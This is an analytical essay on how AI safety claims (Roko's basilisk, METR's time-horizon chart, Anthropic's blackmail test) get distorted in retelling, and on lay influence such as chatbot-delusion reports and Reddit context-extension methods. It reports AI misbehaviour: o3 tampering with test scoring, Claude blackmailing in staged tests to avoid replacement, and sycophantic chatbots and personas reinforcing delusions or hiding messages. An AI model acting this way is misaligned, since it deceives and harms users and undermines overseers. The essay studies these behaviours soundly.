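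Understanding an instruction means knowing what the speaker wants, which is different from being motivated to do it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's family does, and use that knowledge to steal. In the same way, an AI that wanted only paperclips could know exactly what its makers had hoped for and use that knowledge mainly to predict when they would try to switch it off. Rob Bensinger gave this answer in the title of a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

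This reply defends the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such a machine, and some people think current models make that less likely. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Earlier writing on alignment had treated it as extremely hard to put human values into a form a machine could use. If a model's judgment is good enough, developers can use it to train or check other systems. Yudkowsky and others answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett said he hadn't accused them of believing otherwise. He was arguing that one part of the problem had turned out easier than expected.

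The r/ControlProblem question also contains a better argument than it might seem to. Copilot knows what "don't be an ass" means and also behaves accordingly, because developers train chatbots to do what people mean. In these systems, understanding and cooperation come largely from the same training, so good behavior is at least some evidence about motivation.

It is weaker evidence about situations where a model knows what someone wants but does something else, and small examples of this already exist. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sometimes cheated on its tests by tampering with the scoring. When METR asked the model whether this was what the user intended, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR still searches its test runs for cheating, with software and by hand. Exploiting a scoring program is far less serious than dismantling the planet, but it shows that a real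 system can know what someone wants and not do it.

Present models are good evidence against the popular story of a literal-minded machine, and some evidence that training on human language makes utterly alien goals less likely. But we can't infer from them how a much more capable system would behave if it no longer needed anyone's approval.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko published *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. The burden in the title was the pressure on people who felt they ought to give everything they had to prevent human extinction. One passage of the post became far more famous than the rest.

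Roko borrowed from work on decision theory about agents that can influence each other without communicating, by predicting each other. He imagined a future AI that has good aims and would like to have existed sooner, because people die each day it doesn't exist. It couldn't send a message into the past, but people in 2010 could try to predict how it would treat them. If they expected it to punish anyone who had known about the danger and hadn't given all they could, some might give more. The AI might therefore have a reason to be the sort of agent that carries out the punishment.

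The argument has several flaws. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not, so punishing them achieves nothing unless the AI has some reason to stick to a policy whose benefits lie in the past. The threat also works only if people predict that policy and give in to it. If they ignore the threat, an AI gains nothing by being the kind that would carry it out. One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping.

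Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, deleted the post, and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Many readers concluded that he believed the argument. In a 2014 discussion on the subreddit r/Futurology, he said that it had never occurred to him that Roko was right. He had been shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would harm anyone who heard it, and then promptly published it. The post also seemed to him close to other ideas that might be harmful and couldn't do anyone any good.

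That explanation is plausible, but it came four years later, after a good deal of mockery. Yudkowsky's 2010 comment had referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought", which makes the readers' conclusion easier to understand. Roko also reported that the idea had given terrible nightmares to someone at MIRI (then under a different name), so the legend exaggerates a fear that at least one person had.

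The legend reached a wide audience in July 2014, when David Auerbach wrote about it in the online magazine *Slate* under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He opened with a mock warning that reading the article might condemn the reader to eternal torment. He described the AI that hands out punishments as "somewhat malevolent". In Roko's post, the punishing AI was the one people hoped to build, and the idea was disturbing because even a benevolent system might have a reason to threaten people.

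In the shortest popular version of Roko's basilisk, a future AI will torture everyone who didn't help to create it, and LessWrong's users believe this. Roko described the torture only as a possibility, and the site's founder rejected the argument. Roko's version raises a fairly technical question about when a rational agent should give in to threats. Readers of the popular version are more likely to be frightened, or to decide that the whole subject of AI risk is a cult.

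LessWrong is partly to blame, because deleting the post made it much more interesting and much harder to check. For years, anyone who wanted to know what Roko had written had to rely on copies and summaries, often by people who found the affair hilarious. People couldn't correct the summaries on LessWrong because they weren't allowed to discuss them there.

### METR's chart of task length

People misread METR's chart even though it comes with data, margins of error and a list of frequently asked questions. Newcomers usually see a steep line and a number of hours beside a model's name.

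To get that number, METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. In a standard form of such a curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t is:

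P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

β controls how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the model's "50% time horizon". When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one-half. With an illustrative β of 0.7, a model with a ten-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about two and a half hours.

One of METR's main authors listed the chart's limits in January 2026, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses many of the same misunderstandings. The table combines the two.

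| Common reading | What METR measured |
|---|---|
| AI can work alone for this long | How long the task takes a person; the AI is usually several times faster |
| AI can do any work of this length | Mostly software and related research tasks; horizons for using a computer by sight were 40–100 times shorter |
| AI does such work reliably | The length at which the model would succeed half the time |
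| AI can replace an experienced employee for this long | Self-contained tasks, timed on people who knew little about the project, like new hires |
| The hours are exact | For Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

The top of that last interval is about eleven times the bottom. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks with very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

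People began overgeneralizing from the chart almost as soon as METR published it in March 2025. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts extended the result to tasks in general, though METR had made no such claim. None of the tweets he had seen considered that a result about software might not apply to the rest of cognition. The LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* corrected readers who thought the study predicted that AI would be able to automate much of the economy within five years.

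Those readers had a basis for the five years. METR's author stands by an extrapolation in which AI can do tasks that take a person one working month (167 hours) in about 2030. But these are software and research tasks, and the author warns that doubling the length of tasks AI can do does not double the amount of work people can hand over to it. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

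Correcting the mistakes also seems to produce new ones. In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published an article about the chart, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. A summary by the aggregator AInauten News, under the same title, states that the AI community systematically misreads the chart. It also describes the chart as a bar chart that counts how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. The chart isn't a bar chart and doesn't count hacking tasks.

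Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, writes that, as a general rule, a measure that becomes a meme gains popularity and loses precision. In a small example from his own introduction, he says that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours, but doesn't mention that METR would expect the model to fail at them half the time.

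A change in one number can matter more than any of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed task length doubling every four months. Four months is close to the recent pace, but METR's long-run figure was six to seven months. Over five years, task length grows about 380-fold if it doubles every seven months and almost 33,000-fold if it doubles every four.

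By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks took people that long. METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

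The update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks a computer can check still looked exponential, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A retelling that included only the progress or only the shortcomings would mislead readers.

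### Critics of the chart

Statisticians and hobbyists have since tested how robust the chart's message is. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The individual horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error the size of the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The slope of the line is therefore better evidence than any model's position on it, although most people who share the chart talk about the newest model.

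Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

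Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a harsher criticism, using figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from another index of AI ability and compared them with the companies' own figures, at an 80% success rate. For the same models, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, he estimated 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and so puts that figure at about 12 minutes.

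This is strong evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of how soon AI will take over ordinary research work, but weaker evidence that the chart is wrong. METR has said all along that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and the 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement. Critics have also asked whether the index he used was suitable and how he dealt with tasks that may be impossible. Skeptics, too, can read too much into a measurement. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and real work, but in his headline he blames the chart for a claim that came mostly from its readers.

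### Anthropic's blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, Claude played an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers told it to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term.

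Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable. Anthropic also explained that it had built the scenario to leave Claude only two choices, blackmail or acceptance. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

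TechCrunch's headline on May 22 was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained the test, but the headline doesn't mention it, and no engineer had tried to take the model offline. The BBC's headline the next day, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", is better because of the "if", but it still omits that Anthropic had invented the company, the engineer and the affair. Readers could easily shorten either headline to "an AI blackmailed its engineer", which presents a test scenario as a real event with a victim.

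The difference matters because of what the 84% measures. The chance that a model blackmails someone in ordinary use is roughly:

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail | such a situation)

The test estimated only the last term, and only for a situation that Anthropic had designed to provoke the behavior. Blackmail would be very rare if one conversation in ten million were like the test, but it might not be if companies gave AI agents access to all their email and let them run unattended. The 84% figure doesn't measure how common such situations are.

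Anthropic published a larger study in June, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic also said in the study that it had seen no evidence of this kind of behavior in real deployments, but few of the retellings that quote the 96% mention this.

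People who play down the test can distort it too. The researchers did not tell Claude to blackmail anyone, though people often say they did. Another common claim is that Claude was only playing along with an obvious fiction. In one variation, Anthropic found that Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning, and in 6.5% of runs where it treated the scenario as a test. What a model writes about its beliefs may not be reliable, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude misbehaved because it recognized the scenario as fiction.

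A fair one-sentence version might be that an AI model, in a staged test that left it few other options, often chose blackmail to avoid being replaced. This is longer than the false version but still alarming.

### Are the researcher forums innocent?

Some ideas are already distorted on LessWrong before they reach Reddit. For years, the LessWrong wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer said that any future AGI must have something close to human values if it was not to destroy us. A later edit limited this to an AGI "with full power over the lightcone", meaning everything it could ever reach, and replaced "destroy us" with the loss of most of the future's potential. Another edit changed the statement that human values don't emerge spontaneously to say that they seem unlikely to. These were large corrections to scope and confidence, but a newcomer who repeated the earlier version on Reddit would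 have been accurately quoting the researchers' own reference work.

LessWrong has also had a staged scene that looks like a real event. In March 2024 Mikhail Samin posted a prompt there that instructed Anthropic's Claude 3 to whisper so that nobody would see, and to write a story about its situation. In the post's title, he wrote that Claude 3 claims to be conscious and doesn't want to die. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, used the same prompt to open a long conversation with the model. Claude answered with a story about an AI named Charlie, who longs to speak freely while an organization watches it.

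Shanahan and Singler suggest treating this as a model playing a character, and see little reason to take its claims about its own consciousness at face value. The prompt had already introduced the ideas of secrecy and being watched. Samin's title was literally true, since the model did make the claims, and his post included the prompt. But anyone who saw only the title would have missed the most important condition, as readers of the blackmail headlines did a year later.

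Critics often blame these changes on the forums' taste for vivid examples. The basilisk and the blackmail test support this view, since people will repeat a story about eternal torture or an office affair without its assumptions. Paperclips support it less well because, according to the wiki, people chose them for being dull, and the image became famous partly because such a dull object destroys the world. "Squiggle maximizer" is harder to misread but reaches far fewer readers, since hardly anyone outside the forums uses it.

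Vague statements of probability, such as Bensinger's "very high probability" that a random plan would kill everyone, also cause confusion, though not always by exaggerating. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the IPCC*, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on phrases like "very likely" in sentences from the United Nations' climate panel. Their answers were generally less extreme than the panel's definitions. If the same is true of AI risk, vague wording may make some readers less alarmed than the writer.

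Exact numbers don't solve the problem, because METR and Anthropic both published them with clear conditions and people dropped the conditions. People may even be more likely to repeat an exact figure without its conditions, since "sixteen hours" and "84%" sound complete, while "a fair chance" at least prompts someone to ask what it means.

Researchers also read too much into the METR chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the chart's popularity a worrying sign of how easily flawed research wins "even expert assent" if it fits a story people already accept. That article is one-sided, since the doubling time has held up well in later checks. But LessWrong users did draw large conclusions from little data. Most of the best models' progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours on the chart, and *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in that range.

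That criticism, the post correcting the five-year reading, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis all appeared on LessWrong. Nobody has counted the corrections, but the forums seem better than the large subreddits at producing them, though not obviously better at spreading them. ErnestScribbler's post had 3 karma and no comments in its first days, and an r/singularity reader who had shared the chart would have been unlikely to see it.

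### Measuring the damage

No study seems to have followed a set of AI safety claims from the forums to social media and counted the changes. The nearest comparison comes from health research. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared in social media* (Noah Haber and colleagues, 2018) covers 50 of the academic studies most shared on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and the 64 news articles through which people shared them. Trained reviewers judged how strongly each study supported a causal claim, then compared this with the wording of the studies and news articles.

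The reviewers found the language too strong in 48% of the news articles and 34% of the academic papers, so some of the overstatement was there before journalists covered the research. Of the news articles, 58% also got something wrong about the study's question, results, treatment or subjects. The sample contained only heavily shared work, so it reflects what people on social media were likely to see but can't show whether exaggeration is typical of research in general.

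*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the corresponding papers and news stories. When a press release overstated the evidence that one thing caused another, 81% of the related news stories did too. When it didn't, only 18% did. The press releases may not have caused all of the difference, since press officers and journalists are both tempted to exaggerate some findings. But universities approve their own press releases, so much of the exaggeration had passed through the researchers' institutions before it reached the news.

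Both studies are about medicine, where claims usually concern a measured effect, while many claims on the forums are conceptual and have no agreed correct version. Someone could still adapt the method to AI. The blackmail test and METR's chart would be good places to start because each has a dated original with documented conditions and thousands of public posts to compare with it.

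## Whether lay communities shape research discussion

Ideas can also travel from the public to researchers. A lay community might supply observations, such as screenshots of a chatbot behaving strangely. It might raise a question that researchers hadn't asked, or contribute a method that they go on to use. It might also offer evidence or an argument that leads researchers to give up a belief.

These four kinds of influence are ranked from weakest to strongest by how much of the thinking the lay community does. Someone who collects screenshots from Reddit still has to interpret them, while someone persuaded by a Reddit comment has accepted another person's reasoning. The ranking doesn't measure importance, since one good observation can matter more than a clever method.

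For each case, it helps to ask whether researchers cite the lay source and whether they would probably have reached the same point without it. Citations are easy to look up, but people forget where they picked up an idea, and they also cite sources that didn't influence them. The second question matters more, but answering it always involves some guesswork. Dates are usually the best evidence, because researchers who were working on a question before it came up on Reddit didn't get it from there.

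### Reports of chatbot delusions

In late April 2025, a Reddit user started a thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". The user's partner believed that he was creating the world's first truly recursive AI and that it gave him the answers to the universe. Others described similar cases, including a mother who thought she had "awakened" her ChatGPT. *Rolling Stone* wrote about the thread within a week.

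*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, which Justis Mills posted on LessWrong in July 2025, also cites Reddit threads as its first evidence. Mills quotes a commenter with no history of mental illness who, about a week after first talking to a chatbot, had a psychotic episode that lasted a week and a half and ended up in a mental health facility. The commenter's working hypothesis had been that the chatbot was conscious, and they realized afterward that they had asked leading questions and got leading answers.

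Mills built much of the essay's explanation around that remark. An LLM first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. Developers then train it to give replies that people rate highly. If someone asks leading questions about an awakening, the model can infer what kind of conversation they want and provide it. Mills doubts that the model is trying to trick anyone.

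In this case lay users supplied the observations, and one of them supplied part of the analysis, but others had already raised the question. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had asked in a journal in August 2023 whether chatbots would produce delusions in people prone to psychosis, and Yudkowsky had speculated on Twitter in October 2024 that LLMs might drive some people into clinical psychosis. Researchers already knew that chatbots tend to flatter their users, and would probably have reached Mills's explanation without Reddit, though perhaps later and with less vivid examples.

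A researcher at AE Studio commented that the essay was too quick to treat the users as deluded. In the company's experiments, suppressing a model's deception-related features made it claim subjective experience, while activating them made it deny having any. The researcher thought it at least equally plausible that lay users were encountering something real without the vocabulary to describe it. Mills replied that AI consciousness was an open question, but that a chatbot almost certainly doesn't become conscious because of a special conversation with one user.

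The two disagreed less than it first seemed. The researcher accepted that random people talking to ChatGPT could not provide evidence good enough to settle the question, which was why AE Studio was running experiments. Lay reports may have made AE Studio's work seem more relevant, but its evidence came from inside the models.

### Lopez's search of Reddit

Adele Lopez relied on Reddit much more heavily for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which appeared on LessWrong in September 2025. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with their "newly psychotic humans".

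The accounts were surprisingly similar. A typical user reported in April 2025 that an AI persona had awakened, usually in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. In May the user introduced the persona to several subreddits about AI sentience, often with a long manifesto. By June the pair had a project, such as a new subreddit, a campaign for AI rights, or a collection of "seeds" (prompts meant to awaken similar personas for other people). By July the AI was writing almost everything the account posted. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because so many were obsessed with spirals.

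Lopez tried a few of the seeds and found that about half produced the right sort of persona, even in the newer GPT-5. The experiment was small, but it shows why public posts can be more useful than second-hand stories, since other people could copy the same prompts and test them.

The search also changed Lopez's view of the problem, because psychosis turned out to be the exception and some cases looked harmless or even helpful. Lopez concluded that most of the personas were parasitic, meaning they spread through their users while harming them, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez added that parasites in nature usually don't intend harm.

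This is the best example of lay posts changing what a LessWrong writer believed. The influence was unusual, though, because the Reddit users were mostly arguing that their AIs were conscious and deserved rights. Lopez learned from their posts by treating them as examples to study, without being persuaded by their arguments.

Lopez gives good evidence that the pattern exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because people who post manifestos are much easier to find than people who have the same conversations in private. Lopez lists apparent risk factors, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but had no comparison group. The dates are more useful, since Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the beginning of April. That is too early for the famously flattering update of late April to have caused the rise, and Lopez suspects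 an update from March 27.

Later writers on LessWrong took up the idea. *Persona Parasitology* calls Lopez's post "definitive" and uses concepts from parasitology to work out what the comparison predicts. But a commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected to the comparison, arguing that users who sincerely believe these personas are sentient and in danger may be spreading them as a misguided form of humanitarian aid. The objection has some force, since Lopez gives much less detail about users' motives than about their posts.

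It is also unclear which Reddit thread, if any, prompted Lopez's essay. *Part Two*, a podcast episode about chatbots as cult leaders, infers that the essay was directly inspired by a July 2025 thread on r/HighStrangeness, a subreddit about the paranormal. But Lopez has said the reason for writing up the findings was how often the personas tried to hide messages in their text. The thread may still have contributed, but their similar subjects and dates don't establish that it did.

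### A survey of blog readers

Neither Mills nor Lopez could say how many people this was happening to. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, tried to find out in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, on Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to respond, and got 4,156 responses.

The survey asked whether anyone close to the respondent had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant the respondent, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers:

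4,156 × (100 + 50) = 623,400 people

77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,100

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 people a year, since LLMs had been popular for only about a year. To check the method, he asked respondents how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin. Their answers implied rates of 1.2% and 0.3%, compared with true US rates of about 1.3% and 0.4%.

That is an impressive check on the number of acquaintances, but it doesn't test whether respondents can recognize AI psychosis. People who know that a friend is named Michael may not know that he spends his evenings trying to help a chatbot awaken. Alexander accepts that the estimate covers only cases that friends would notice.

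Many of the cases also had other possible causes. Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions and set aside six that didn't seem psychotic.

| What respondents described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic before using AI | 19 |
| Not psychotic before, but with major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, now somewhat "crackpottish" | 16 |
| No known risk factors, now fully psychotic | 6 |

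Alexander's strict estimate of about 1 in 100,000 a year counts only the last group. It depends on six descriptions by friends and relatives, so chance could easily make it wrong by a factor of two. Some of the people described may also have had risk factors that the respondent didn't know about.

Alexander presents the result as a rough estimate where nobody had a better one, which seems fair. The result is weak evidence of influence from Reddit, because he introduces the phenomenon with links to *The New York Times* and *Psychology Today*, not to Reddit or LessWrong. Lay people supplied all the data, but they did so by answering a survey that a psychiatrist had designed.

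### What academic studies cite

Cases also reached the academic studies through the press. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests how LLMs respond to simulated users who are developing delusions, cites a review that identified 17 possible cases in media reports, but warns that these were not clinically validated. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites news stories and the Human Line Project, which had documented almost 300 cases. The paper also mentions at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases.

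Some of this coverage, including *Rolling Stone*'s, started with Reddit threads, so the threads may have influenced academics who never read them. Newspapers also found cases through lawsuits, doctors and families, so academics would probably have heard about the problem without the threads.

The 2026 paper contributes a mathematical model of how the beliefs grow, in which the user is a rational agent who updates by Bayes' theorem. As a simpler example, suppose someone gives their theory a 1% chance of being right and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a correct theory as a wrong one. Each round of praise doubles the odds they assign to the theory. After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the user is about 91% confident. If the chatbot praises everything, its praise isn't evidence, and the user should still be at 1%.

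The user does the arithmetic perfectly but has a mistaken belief about the chatbot, so the careful probabilistic reasoning that LessWrong teaches does not fully protect people from being misled. The paper considers making chatbots tell only the truth, but a chatbot could still mislead people by mentioning only the facts that favor their theory.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines users' own conversations, which brings it closer to lay experience. One user asked for a ritual message to preserve a chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot said the message had caused "emergent behavior". The message closely resembles the "spores" in Lopez's essay, which are files that users keep so that a persona can return. Another user showed a chatbot articles and friends' accounts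 that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something people wanted to suppress.

These logs are better evidence than Reddit posts because they include what the chatbot wrote and what the user wrote just before it. They also support part of Lopez's description. But a researcher could have requested them after reading a newspaper, so this overlap doesn't show that LessWrong or Reddit prompted the study.

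### Longer context windows on r/LocalLLaMA

r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit for people who run language models on their own computers, is an example of stronger lay influence outside alignment. Many of its members are technically skilled, so it is a lay community only in the sense that r/MachineLearning is one.

In 2023 they wanted a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 words of English. These models keep track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers. For a token at position m, the angle for pair d is:

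angle = m × θ(d), where θ(d) = b^(−2d/D)

Here b is 10,000 and D is 128, which gives 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. The pairs rotate at different speeds, a little like the hands of a clock. The fastest pair helps the model tell neighboring tokens apart, and the slowest helps it tell distant ones apart. Beyond position 2,048, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's output soon becomes incoherent.

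In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev described on a blog a simple way to extend a model's context window, which is to multiply every position by the old length divided by the new one. If the window becomes four times as long, the model treats position 6,000 as position 1,500, so the angles that encode position stay within the range used in training.

Researchers at Meta published the same idea that month, apparently having developed it independently. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) mentions the hobbyist's post as concurrent work that the researchers heard about just before releasing their own. The paper adds a mathematical argument for why squeezing positions into the trained range is more stable than going beyond it, and tests on models with up to 65 billion parameters.

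Squeezing the positions has a cost, because it slows the fast hands as well as the slow ones and makes neighboring tokens harder to distinguish. Within days, an r/LocalLLaMA user called bloc97 proposed leaving the positions alone and changing b instead:

b′ = b × s^(D/(D − 2))

The number s is how many times longer the window should be. If s is 4, b rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The slowest pair then turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed, the fastest doesn't slow down, and the others fall in between. bloc97 reported that this extended LLaMA's window without further training.

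Bowen Peng, who ran the account, then became the first author of *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a refined version of the method. The paper cites the Reddit posts, including one by Quesnelle, and notes that Meta's Code Llama used the method from bloc97's post. Meta was working on the same problem, so someone else would probably have found the method before long. Still, the post clearly contributed a method to research, is cited for it, and plausibly made it available sooner.

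One explanation is that researchers adopt outsiders' work when it is easy to check. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could change a few lines of code, give the model a long document, and measure how well it predicted the next token. This took an afternoon at most, and they didn't have to trust bloc97 or read a manifesto first.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, fit the same explanation. Reddit and Discord users were trading them soon after ChatGPT's release, and anyone could test one by pasting it into the chatbot. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected more than a thousand from public communities and websites and tested several models' defenses against them. Lopez used the seeds in a similar way. In all three cases, researchers could use what lay people had made without accepting their account of why it worked.

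Three successes can't establish the explanation, because people remember the ideas that researchers adopted. A test would also need to include useful, easy-to-try ideas that researchers ignored. Skill might explain the successes instead, since Peng could write a research paper and most Reddit users can't. If the explanation is right, an outsider to alignment research who has a prompt or a short experiment should have a much better chance of influencing researchers than one who has an equally good new theory of human values.

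### Submissions inspired by chatbots

Most outsiders who approach LessWrong with help from a chatbot bring theories. In July 2025, the moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts claiming to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to LLMs. Raemon asked whether someone could write a standard post to talk these users out of it, and Mills wrote the essay on awakened chatbots in response.

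Raemon corrected this figure in the same discussion. Another moderator's table showed an average of about eight posts a day for the previous month, up from less than one earlier, but it left out that month's 80 comments. Including them gives between 10 and 11 submissions a day, at the bottom of the original range. Raemon was still puzzled, because the staff seemed to be processing about 30 new users each morning and rejecting most of them for AI-written text. Some of those users had probably written other kinds of AI-assisted posts.

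Around March 2026, despite the correction, Raemon recalled the earlier number as 15 to 20 a day, which was higher than the original estimate. By then there were far fewer posts about awakenings. Many newcomers instead described months of machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT, often adding that they weren't experts but had tried in good faith to check the results.

The staff don't seem to have published a daily count of delusional posts for 2026. During an argument about AI text, Oliver Habryka linked to 12 obviously AI-written posts from the previous 12 hours and said there had been others. His count includes every kind of AI-written post, so it can't be compared with the 2025 figure to show a trend. For scale, one user counted 507 accepted posts on the site in February 2026, about 18 a day.

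Chatbots are partly responsible for sending these people to LessWrong. After Raemon's post, another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and every one included LessWrong in its suggestions. Lightcone Infrastructure believes language models send the site hundreds to thousands of visitors a day. Many of the people submitting had probably never visited the site before a chatbot recommended it, so the number of submissions is a poor guide to how many LessWrong readers have delusions.

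Lightcone's chart of rejected posts shows a jump in March 2025, which Lightcone blames on an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. Lopez suspects the March 27 update, which would have had only five days to affect that month's total. LessWrong also adopted its first full policy on AI-written text that month, and a stricter policy would increase rejections even if submissions stayed the same. Submissions did surge, but the chart can't show how much of the initial jump in rejections came from the chatbot.

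### The chance that a good idea gets read

This volume of submissions may do the most harm to the few outsiders who are right. Suppose one AI-written submission in 200 contains a valuable idea, and a moderator needs half an hour to check each one. At eight submissions a day, moderators would spend four hours a day reading and find one valuable idea every 25 days, or once per 100 hours of reading. These numbers are invented, but even a much higher success rate would leave moderators little time for anything else.

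In practice they read much faster. Habryka has estimated that skimming and rejecting such posts takes 5 to 15 minutes a day. Spread over a dozen posts, that is 25 to 75 seconds each. A moderator can recognize a chatbot's style in that time but can't evaluate a new theory. LessWrong admits in its standard refusal notice that the staff don't have time to review every AI essay thoroughly.

Mills explains why a chatbot's help hurts someone with a good idea. The chatbot is enthusiastic regardless of the idea's quality, so a paper written with it will read the same whether the idea is brilliant or worthless. Readers who have gone through dozens of worthless papers stop reading when they recognize the style. Mills advises people to write the idea themselves in a few sentences and show it to other humans. He thinks broken English now puts readers off less than polished AI prose.

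In the discussion under Raemon's 2026 post, one commenter argued that the site should judge writing by its quality, whether or not an AI wrote it. As a demonstration, the commenter included a version of the same comment written by Claude Opus 4.6, which had taken about a tenth of the time. Two readers found the AI version emptier than the original. The commenter reread it, agreed, and withdrew much of the argument, admitting that AI text is good enough at first glance to make people forget to criticize it.

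Newcomers who don't use AI suffer too. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of that forum says they want to give new users a chance, but find that most long, complicated posts by new accounts are AI-written and that even reading the titles has become tiring. A commenter adds that posts once took much longer to write than to read, so a post's existence was some evidence that the author thought it worth the effort. A chatbot can write a post faster than people can read it, so most of the effort now falls on readers.

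Others there objected to a ban. One worked more than 60 hours a week and often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not sharing it. This person had identified with the community for about six years and felt increasingly alienated from it. Another thought that explaining why people's ideas are wrong helps them get unstuck, and that readers underestimate the value of this. Someone else preferred to rely on karma, since a post that is hard to assess will get few votes and bother few people.

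Karma is better at shielding readers from bad posts than at keeping good ideas from being overlooked. A post with few votes looks the same whether people read it and disliked it or never opened it. Feedback is more promising, but a useful reply might take an hour to write, while a chatbot can produce another confident draft in seconds.

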